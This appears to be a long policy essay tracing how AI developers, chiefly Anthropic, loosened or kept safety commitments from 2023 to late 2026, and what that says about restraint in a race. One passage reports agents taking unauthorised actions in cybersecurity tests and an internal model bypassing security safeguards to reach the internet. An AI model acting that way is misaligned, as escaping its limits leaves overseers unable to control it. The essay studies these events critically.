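Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October, dropped the emergency clause after thirteen months. A footnote covers the case where a rival passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so poses "a serious risk for the world". Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" for its own models in that case, because those models would add only a small amount of risk. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk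 from AI systems, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

Anthropic had rejected this argument a year earlier and still partly rejected it. When it tested whether a model could help people make weapons, it still compared the model with what people could find online in 2023, so a rival's newer model could not make Anthropic's seem harmless by comparison. But once a model had crossed the threshold, it could now need fewer safeguards if a rival had been careless. Anthropic listed eleven notable changes at the end of the document but did not mention the new footnote or the removal of the emergency clause.

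In 2023 Anthropic imagined loosening its limits to help stop a catastrophe. The 2024 footnote instead justifies loosening them on the grounds that this would do little additional harm, even if it didn't help stop a catastrophe. That is much easier to claim than what Walzer requires of leaders, who must believe that breaking the limit will save their people.

The rest of the 2024 policy was demanding. Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. If the company lacked the required safeguards, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Without such measures, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until security was good enough. Anthropic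 expected to need the stronger restrictions only rarely.

OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. If another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements, subject to four conditions:

1. It would rigorously confirm that the risk had really changed.
2. It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
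3. It would judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. It would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's footnote, which set no minimum. But the fourth depends on the rival's safeguards. If the rival had almost none, OpenAI could drop most of its own, as long as it could still meet the third condition. OpenAI judges for itself whether all four conditions are met, though it promised to share information to support its comparison with the rival.

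Other developers had less need for a separate exception because their limits already contained one. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted them too. That month, Meta promised to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk the company could not reduce, but it counted a risk as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a rival's model already made the attack possible, Meta could argue that its own did not uniquely enable it, an argument Anthropic had ruled out in 2023. The exception in xAI's August 2025 policy depended more on a model's benefits than on rivals. The policy allowed xAI to release a model that posed a high risk of misuse in cyberattacks if,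 for example, the model helped defenders more than attackers.

Anthropic also loosened some smaller limits as it came close to them, according to the update notes of Anthropic (2026) and the changelog of its policy. In its first year it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and its next policy allowed six months. In 2023 it promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. In March 2025 it dropped the general promise to define each level in advance, because dangerous abilities did not fall into neat levels, and promised to review all its thresholds whenever it strengthened its safeguards.

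On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic decided that its ASL-3 security did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders. Until then it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company explained that weapons risks came mainly from large numbers of users getting round a model's protections, not from the few employees who might be able to steal it. That may well be right, but narrowing the requirement so soon before having to meet it invites suspicion.

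### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

After these changes, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with its main promise, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic gave up that commitment in the next version, the 3.0 rewrite, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes its earlier promise as a commitment to keep the company's own risks acceptable whether or not other frontier developers did so. Anthropic now argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers, which a careful developer could increase by pausing alone. It calls this a collective action problem, in which people acting separately get a worse result than they could together. It adds that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to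 prepare for. The policy still contained the same words in July.

In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained why its old approach had failed. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous, and a long laboratory trial it had supported was still inconclusive. Such studies also took so long that stronger models were available before the studies ended.

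Anthropic's other two reasons were that politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for more advanced models. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. ASL-3, by contrast, had proved feasible at a reasonable cost. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

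The difficulty of the safeguards doesn't by itself justify dropping the promise, because Anthropic had promised to pause in exactly that situation. Pausing while other developers continue would also have to do more harm than good. Anthropic's announcement is mostly about the difficulty. The argument about harm appears in the policy itself, without an estimate of the harm's likelihood or size.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends to the industry. For AI that can automate the work of large research teams, it recommends that developers show that even leading states could not steal or misuse a model to cause a catastrophe. In 2024, Anthropic expected to require itself to protect against theft by states. Its own plan now promises ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development, systematic alignment tests and published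 reports, all of which it could deliver while still having a model that a hostile state could steal.

An appendix sets out three situations in which the company's duties depend on its competitors:

1. Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead in building a "highly capable" model. It will delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
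2. Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, is careful. If Anthropic has strong evidence of this, it will match or exceed their overall standard of safety and delay until it can.
3. A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match the result, but will not necessarily delay.

None of the three requires Anthropic to delay when the race is close and one serious rival is careless, or when Anthropic lacks good evidence either way. Amodei estimates that American developers have only small leads over one another, which suggests that a close race is normal. The appendix also changes what Anthropic needs evidence for. In 2024, it would treat a model as dangerous if the model's safety was in doubt, so it needed evidence to go ahead. Under the appendix, it has to wait only if it has evidence about its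 competitors.

If Anthropic thinks that the industry's AI poses a high risk and relies partly on the marginal-risk argument to go ahead, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees the company, must approve the report along with the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. This is a real check that neither the 2024 footnote nor OpenAI's clause includes. But Anthropic doesn't say who decides whether the argument plays a major role, and it can change the policy without the trust's approval as long as it consults the trust first.

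### Later versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic had revised the new policy four times by July 2026. In April it stated more clearly that it could pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover, and that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. It later let the trust request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. Until July, all regularly cleared staff had to receive completely unredacted reports. Anthropic then lowered the requirement to at least 200 employees, citing the need to protect sensitive information in a growing company. The others would still receive minimally redacted reports.

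The most important revisions changed what counts as a "highly capable" model, because the first two situations in the appendix depend on it. Anthropic had used a similar measure since 2024, when it set a threshold at two years of normal progress in a single year. It estimated at the time that the effective compute behind the best models was growing about 35-fold a year, so two years' growth would be roughly a thousandfold (35 × 35).

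By July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) listed two ways to cross the threshold. The first is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the company to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of AI progress. It must measure the doubling against both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automated research must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and progress must seem likely to accelerate further.

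Anthropic also settled a difficult case in July, deciding that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools only kept progress steady while other things slowed it down, even if progress would have been far slower without them. This makes the threshold harder to reach. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The announcement counts against reading the July decision as an attempt to avoid the threshold, especially since Anthropic had said the day before that its newest released model did not seem to meet it.

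That determination matters for the appendix, which covers both models Anthropic already has and models it is about to develop. Now, whether the company must delay depends largely on its evidence about its rivals.

Anthropic may add new limits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic planned in its October roadmap to create a policy framework on the speed of research, in addition to limits on releasing dangerous models. In November, Amodei said he hoped to formalise the company's recent voluntary steps over time.

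### How the trigger moved

The table compares the main exceptions with the five-part test for a supreme emergency. For Anthropic in 2026, it applies the test to the reasons for going ahead when the appendix does not require a delay.

| Policy | Gravity | Imminence | Necessity | Chance of success | Limit in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Yes: global catastrophe | Yes | Partly: it must consult governments, but need not try other options first | Partly: AI must be useful in the defence | No |
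| Anthropic, October 2024 | Partly: "a serious risk for the world" | Partly: a rival must have passed a threshold or be about to | No | No: its own added risk need only be small | No |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | No | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Partly: a rival's system must be high-risk | No: the system must be out, but disaster need not be near | Partly: it must stay safer than the rival | No: overall risk need only not rise meaningfully | No |
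| Anthropic, February 2026 | Partly: it fears a less safe world | No: the situation "has not yet arisen" | No | Partly: it argues that staying in the race protects safety research | Partly: a duty to delay returns if it gains a clear lead or all its rivals are careful |

In 2023, Anthropic's example of a reason to loosen its limits was an imminent global catastrophe. In 2024, the trigger was a rival about to pass a threshold without safeguards. Since February 2026, an ordinary close race has been enough to free Anthropic from any duty to pause, unless it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful. A low score on Walzer's conditions doesn't make an exception wrong, because those conditions are for deliberately killing civilians, and a company can have good reasons to lift a limit it set. But it does mean that, for most of these exceptions, meeting the policy's written conditions isn't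 enough to show that a company is acting in a supreme emergency.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic who became its Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, defended the change in an interview with Time. He said it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". This is the collective-action argument, and it would apply to any developer in a close race.

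Karnofsky argued in defence that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar promises. The policy did allow revisions from the start, but the warning is harder to find in the 2023 text. Anthropic wrote there that it expected most updates to be incremental, described loosening the policy only in an extreme emergency, and refused to treat rivals' dangerous models as an excuse. It added the warning about careless rivals in a footnote in October 2024.

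People had good reason to take the original promise seriously. Anthropic had called its requirements binding and promised to keep enough money for a pause. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, argued in *RSPs Are Pauses Done Right* that policies like Anthropic's were a better way to get a pause than a general call for one, because they specified when a developer had to stop and what would let it start again. Amodei has also written that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for. Anyone who joined because of the promise to pause could fairly feel misled.

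Anthropic did not strictly break the promise, though, because it changed the text openly and through its own procedure before the promise had required it to stop. The timing makes this less reassuring. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have required a written case about the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals, not an automatic pause. But Anthropic expected harder requirements later, and said it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached them.

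Defenders can reasonably say that a company that expects to break a promise should say so early. Williams and Freund reported that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous. A company that can disclose a risk without having to stop may describe it more candidly. Chris Painter, policy director at the evaluation group METR, saw some value in the new reporting but told Time that he was worried about a "frog-boiling" effect. Without thresholds that force a decision, danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm.

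A promise made by one developer alone can also influence its competitors. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. This is evidence that its example mattered, though both companies' policies later allowed them to relax safeguards if a rival did. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a credible promise of full safety helps a team with one rival but hurts a team with four. Anthropic's position is closer to that of the team with four rivals, which supports Kaplan's argument if the model is roughly right.

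How people judge the change may depend on what they think would be enough to make AI safe. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was written eight months later and is about the company in general. It describes the company's safety culture as relatively strong but inadequate, and argues that a company can be the best available and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". People who think careful engineering will solve the problem can accept a developer that stays in the race and reports its risks honestly, but whether the developer would stop matters much more to those who think nobody yet knows how to make such AI safe.

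Kaplan's argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had to give up the promise in February 2026. The exception Anthropic wrote in 2024 already let it lower its safeguards if a careless rival posed a serious risk, which was much of the situation it feared. It could have kept the promise to pause, added a similar exception for safeguards that no single company could provide, and required the board and the trust to approve any use of either exception. It would then have had to name the danger and defend its decision in public each time it wanted to go ahead.

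## What have developers done under competitive pressure?

Anthropic's policy now allows it to continue development during an ordinary close race, and several of its rivals had given themselves similar freedom earlier, though none of them has to use it. A company can be more or less careful than its policy requires, and the only way to find out which is to look at what it does when caution would put it at a disadvantage.

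### Scores for cheap promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights and publish safety reports. Nine more companies had signed by July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all sixteen companies. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024.

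The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A zero in this study can mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise and published nothing about it. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, and some signatories hardly develop models. The scores are therefore a better measure of openness than of compliance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and criticize the White House commitments for including no way to check on the companies.

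*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) similarly examined the Seoul promises of 2024, scoring twelve companies' safety policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The standard was demanding, but a company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%. Most of the policies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who would decide.

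These scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did. They also date from before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so its first place is for a policy it has since replaced. At least sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, agreeing to each publish a safety policy by the next summit, in February 2025. Stelling and colleagues counted only twelve policies late that year, so at least four signatories seem to have broken their promise, missing the deadline by months.

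Neither study provides much evidence about an existential race, because a company can keep most of these promises without falling behind its competitors. Examples include paying outsiders to report security flaws and funding some safety research.

### Safety reports that came late

Safety reports are also inexpensive, but they take time to write, and in 2025 several developers released models without waiting for them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published its model card, a short safety report, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a separate safety report. xAI released Grok 4 in July but did not publish a report until August. xAI had already missed its own May deadline for finishing its safety policy.

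Google said that its first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Both companies were reinterpreting the White House pledge they made in 2023. OpenAI had the better case, because the original pledge covered only models more powerful than the industry's best, and GPT-4.1 wasn't OpenAI's strongest, whereas Google had introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most intelligent model yet. xAI never signed the pledge, but it broke its own promise outright by missing a deadline it had set.

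These lapses were small, and poor organisation may explain them just as well as competition does. But a developer could hardly claim that publishing a report on time would have made it lose the race.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic faced a much more expensive choice in February 2026. The US Defense Department was using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, under a contract worth up to $200 million, and wanted permission to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to lift its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree.

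Anthropic did not agree. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. The label also threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors, and the company challenged it in court. Within hours of the department's decision, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Atlas Daily describes the deal as leaving broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens, but OpenAI said it ruled out mass domestic surveillance.

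Anthropic kept its limits here, even though doing so hurt the company and the marginal-risk argument favored agreeing. A rival was ready to supply the department instead, so Anthropic's refusal probably did little to restrict what the armed forces could do with AI.

But that same week Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. The two decisions are easier to reconcile if Anthropic cares more about staying at the frontier than about any particular customer. It lost money and goodwill in Washington when it lost the department's business, but it could keep training models as fast as before. If it had paused, it would have lost its place in the race. The dispute is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for a principle, but much weaker evidence that it would give up the lead. The limits also applied to how customers used its models, not to whether Anthropic trained or released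 them.

### Holding back Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools, and gave up sales to everyone else. Anthropic had not promised to do this and said that its safety policy did not require it, so the decision doesn't show a developer keeping a commitment.

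Anthropic later released a version of the model to the public, four days before it filed for its IPO. The Next Web presents this as part of a paradox, that the people best qualified to warn about advanced AI also stand to make trillions from it. The timing looks convenient, but the public model, Claude Fable 5, came with safety controls. If Anthropic withheld the model until it had suitable controls, it did what it said it would.

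The US government was not satisfied with those controls. On 10 June somebody posted a technique on X that was supposed to get round them. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up only "minor, previously known vulnerabilities". On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. Because the withdrawal was forced, it is not evidence for or against the company's own restraint.

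### The slowdown of autumn 2026

In early June, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed publicly about who should be able to slow AI down. Anthropic thought everyone would benefit from being able "to slow or temporarily pause" development. OpenAI argued that democratic governments must set the rules, "not private companies acting alone" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI had both slowed some of their work by September, after their models had misbehaved. In July Anthropic disclosed that its agents had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. It stopped outside testing of its unreleased models' cyber abilities, and for several weeks it paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It made these pauses public on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*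 (2026). OpenAI had already disclosed a pause of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In September OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Even a company that cares only about its own business has an obvious reason to stop and repair its restrictions when a model has just escaped them.

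On 12 September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He argued that a pause would have helped little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He wrote that current models, by contrast, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it, not to stop training.

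Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, both responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). President Trump objected. At the end of the month the main American developers signed his voluntary accord, but none had yet promised a specific delay.

On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, though it did not base this on observations of its current models. METR had examined internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic's invitation, and a few days before the announcement it estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. ABC News reported that METR's researchers believed much of the increase came from AI itself.

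Anthropic deserves some credit for this announcement, because it was about to sell shares to the public and could have waited for stronger evidence. But crossing the threshold no longer triggered an automatic pause, so Anthropic had less to lose by being honest than it might have had under the older policy. Defenders of the February rewrite had predicted roughly this.

InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) describes several announcements OpenAI made that month. On 18 November it published an account of its safeguards from training to release. A central system called Control Room tracks what models do in its research environment and can stop a task's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI also disclosed that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet its safety requirements. Four days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a common measure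 of ability and promise not to pass a set level until they reached specific milestones in monitoring and safety. The commitment would be conditional, since no developer would have to stop alone.

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

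Six days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. He said that no safety or security incident lay behind the decision. Anthropic had also taken several other steps:

- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. Internal tests had found them too weak for more capable models.
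- It had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it did more testing.
- It had moved dozens of technical employees from the teams that make models more capable to work on safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of the most senior.
- It would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

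Anthropic's 14-day wait doesn't apply to safety research. Amodei had proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long. He argued that even two weeks would prevent the tightest form of self-improvement, in which a new model starts work on its successor as soon as it is finished. He called the wait an experiment and said it might grow longer (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

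Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published two principles for the industry. They proposed a limit on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's, which developers could raise as safety improved. They also wanted developers to prove that their safeguards were good enough before passing each new level of ability. They worried that without shared standards, one company could keep pushing ahead and force more careful ones to follow. But the principles didn't commit OpenAI to any delay of its own.

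### What the other developers did

Google seems to have continued at full speed. On 29 November, the day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu said that AI's help in building its successors was a major reason for the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Kavukcuoglu described this process, which Amodei wanted to limit, as an achievement. Google had recently launched four Gemini 4 models.

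Google DeepMind's leaders had earlier sounded less relaxed. Semafor reported that around the time of Anthropic's February rewrite, Google DeepMind's chief executive and Amodei both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. If Google still held that view in November, carrying on was consistent with it.

Musk approved of Amodei's September essay, but SpaceX does not appear to have delayed anything as a result. Meta does not seem to have announced a slowdown either. These companies may have taken precautions they did not publish, but on the public record, only Anthropic and OpenAI accepted delays that autumn.

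### How much did the delay cost Anthropic?

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" for such a close race. He thinks a "few months" separate American developers. If that means three, six weeks is almost half of the gap. Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic loses less than six weeks of progress from the delay because it did not stop its smaller research projects, which Amodei wrote would "make up some (but far from all) of the delay", according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Anthropic had also released its newest models only three weeks before the announcement, so customers had no immediate reason to leave. Six weeks is about a ninth of the shorter of the two periods that Amodei had said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

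Moving staff may be a greater sacrifice than delaying a training run. A company can try to catch up on the next run, but it can't easily do so with more than 100 fewer people working on capabilities. Amodei said the earlier transfers were for the indefinite future. But outsiders cannot easily check where people are working or what they are doing unless the evaluators inside the company report on it.

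After Anthropic announced the pause, its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and ended the day up almost 16%. Investors may not have been rewarding its caution. Over the weekend there had been rumours that Anthropic had used AI to find a way of defeating encryption, and on 5 December it and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Still, Amodei could not have known how the market would react, and he made the announcement eleven days after the flotation, when a sharp fall would have been particularly embarrassing.

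A leading company can also delay more easily than its rivals. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the size of the leader's advantage determines how much safety it can choose without letting a rival overtake it. Anthropic had just set records on several measures of ability, so its delay is decent evidence of what it will do when it is ahead or level, but weak evidence of what it would do if Google were three months ahead.

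### Did Anthropic's own policy require the delay?

The 10 November announcement triggered the duties in the appendix to Anthropic's policy, but it still seems unlikely that any of them required Anthropic to wait.

One of these duties applies only if Anthropic is clearly ahead. That is hard to show, given Amodei's own estimate of the gap between American companies and Kavukcuoglu's interview, since Google may be getting a similar boost from its own models. At OpenAI, Pachocki expected that AI might bring a cluster of basic advances in training methods as early as 2027.

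Another commitment applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that all its close competitors are careful. OpenAI's pauses and new safeguards make that a little more plausible than it was in the summer. But Amodei was arguing at the time that voluntary restraint could not solve the problem, because a single careless company could endanger the public. He would be unlikely to make that argument if he had strong evidence that every other company was careful.

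Anthropic may also have had to try to match a competitor's better safeguard, though this would not have required it to postpone anything. Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that OpenAI had begun that summer to assess the risks of training and using models internally, and Anthropic may have learnt from it.

The delay fits best with the sentence Anthropic added in April about pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover. As far as outsiders can tell, the appendix would not have stopped the company from starting its training run in November and will not stop it in January. Whether the delay continues depends on whether Anthropic's leaders are satisfied, and they have not published a standard that would let others judge.

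### What the critics thought

Many people who replied to Amodei and Altman online thought the two were putting on a performance. InfoQ took the title of its article from a user who hoped Google would crush both companies. Others said Anthropic would continue its research in private whatever it did about releases. They were partly right, since the smaller projects continued, but the postponed training run was also internal work.

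A more serious complaint is that a company near the front wants to stop others from catching up. David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, accused Amodei of regulatory capture, meaning that Anthropic was promoting laws that would burden its smaller competitors. That may be a fair criticism of the laws Anthropic proposed, but it doesn't explain the delay well, because the delay burdened only Anthropic.

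Karpf wrote in September that he thought Amodei had a conscience and believed what he said, but that Amodei's proposals all benefited Anthropic and would be open to revision as soon as they got in its way. He also noted that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". The November delay counts somewhat against Karpf's prediction, because it did get in Anthropic's way. His remark about going public has held up better. Altman postponed OpenAI's flotation, at least partly for the sake of safety decisions, while Anthropic went public on 19 November as more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters.

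Those protests may partly explain the delay. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the preceding months, and days before the flotation a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei may have acted partly to win back these critics and reassure his own staff. If so, the delay still matters, because it means that public criticism and the risk of losing employees can slow a developer down. But it would be less clear that Anthropic would do the same without that scrutiny.

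Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects more to Anthropic's strategy than to the delay. Amodei admits that Anthropic influences its competitors most when it leads, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top on safety, and that its rivals will copy both. He thinks this is a bad trade-off, because safety at the "top" is still "woefully inadequate" and because Anthropic could set an example from second place. He accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts it, but says that at other times it doesn't.

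His point about second place is strong. Amodei agrees that a company can raise standards without leading, though he thinks the effect is weaker. Anthropic could therefore lose its lead and still keep some of what it says it wants the lead for, which makes it harder to call a longer delay a disaster.

### What would count as a true test?

The table sorts the main episodes by outcome. The last four involved restraint that no specific earlier promise had required.

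| Episode | Earlier promise | Cost of keeping it, or of the restraint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least four Seoul signatories, 2025 | To publish a safety policy by February | Small | Broken |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | To publish safety reports for major models | Small | Reinterpreted; the report came late |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1, April 2025 | The same | Small | Reinterpreted |
| xAI's safety policy, May 2025 | To finish it by its own deadline | Small | Broken; finished in August |
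| Anthropic's promise to pause, February 2026 | To stop if it lacked safeguards | Possibly its place in the race | Rewritten |
| Anthropic and the Defense Department, February 2026 | Two limits on use | A contract worth up to $200 million, and the label | Kept |
| Anthropic's research threshold, November 2026 | To apply its own definition | Moderate | Kept |
| Anthropic's limits on Mythos, April 2026 | None | Lost sales | Voluntary restraint |
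| Anthropic's pauses after incidents, summer 2026 | None specific | Several weeks of some training | Voluntary restraint |
| OpenAI's training delay, September 2026 | None specific | Unknown | Voluntary restraint |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | None specific | At least six weeks, partly recovered | Voluntary restraint |

Developers sometimes broke or reinterpreted promises that would have been easy to keep, and in 2026 two of them made sizeable sacrifices that they had never promised to make. So how much a developer stood to lose doesn't predict very well what it did. But Anthropic rewrote the one promise in the table that could have made a developer lose its place in the race, and it did so before it had to act on the promise. No developer has yet had to choose between keeping such a promise and keeping its place in the race.

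Testing whether a commitment holds in an existential race would require a case where keeping it put the developer at a serious disadvantage. A rival would have to be already ahead, or close enough to overtake the developer during the delay. Nobody outside the company could be forcing it to comply, as the Commerce Department did in June. The developer would also need to have written down in advance what would make it stop, because otherwise it could call any outcome a success.

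The dispute with the Defense Department comes closest to testing whether commitments hold in a race seen as existential. Anthropic had set its limits beforehand, they were expensive to keep, OpenAI was ready to step in, and the government was pressing Anthropic to drop them. But the dispute carried no danger of losing the race itself. The November delay came nearer to that danger, though Anthropic had no written limit to keep and was in a strong position.

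January could provide a better test. Suppose Google or OpenAI releases a clearly stronger model around the new year, and Anthropic's own tests show its security or alignment work is unfinished. Amodei has said Anthropic would then wait longer. If it did, and published the test results behind that decision, that would be much stronger evidence than the first six weeks. If it started training anyway, outsiders might never know the work was unfinished unless the evaluators inside the company were free to tell them.

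## Would the argument justify an AI developer in dropping safeguards?

Suppose the rival about to overtake Anthropic in January is a hostile state's laboratory rather than Google or OpenAI. The state is a month away from AI that would let it dominate every other country permanently, and its leaders intend to use it. Diplomacy and sabotage have failed. One developer in a democracy could still build such AI first, but the safeguards it has promised would take another six weeks. If it keeps its promise, whole peoples will lose their freedom. On Walzer's reasoning, leaders have no right to accept such a defeat on their people's behalf, so the developer should break the promise and bear the guilt.

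Dropping safeguards is in one way easier to justify than bombing German cities, because a developer that skips safety work isn't trying to kill anybody. It exposes people to a danger it hopes to avoid, and even absolutists allow some acts with terrible side effects. If every detail of the story were true, and the rushed model were unlikely to cause a disaster of its own, dropping the safeguards could be justified. But as of December 2026, most of those details don't match what is known about American and Chinese AI.

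### How grave would a Chinese lead be?

Amodei has made part of this case himself. In his September essay, quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he calls the prospect of China pulling ahead in AI a "grave danger" to America and everyone else. He expects Chinese projects to run alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. He thinks that even if they avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

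Lasting military domination might meet Walzer's threshold, which covers threats to a community's "survival and freedom", but it would meet Primoratz's only if extermination or expulsion followed.

It is also unclear how much power a lead would bring. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify four assumptions behind the case for racing:

1. Developers can build extremely capable AI soon.
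2. Whoever controls it, while competitors do not, gains a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to take control over everyone else.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
4. Somebody else is racing too, or soon will be.

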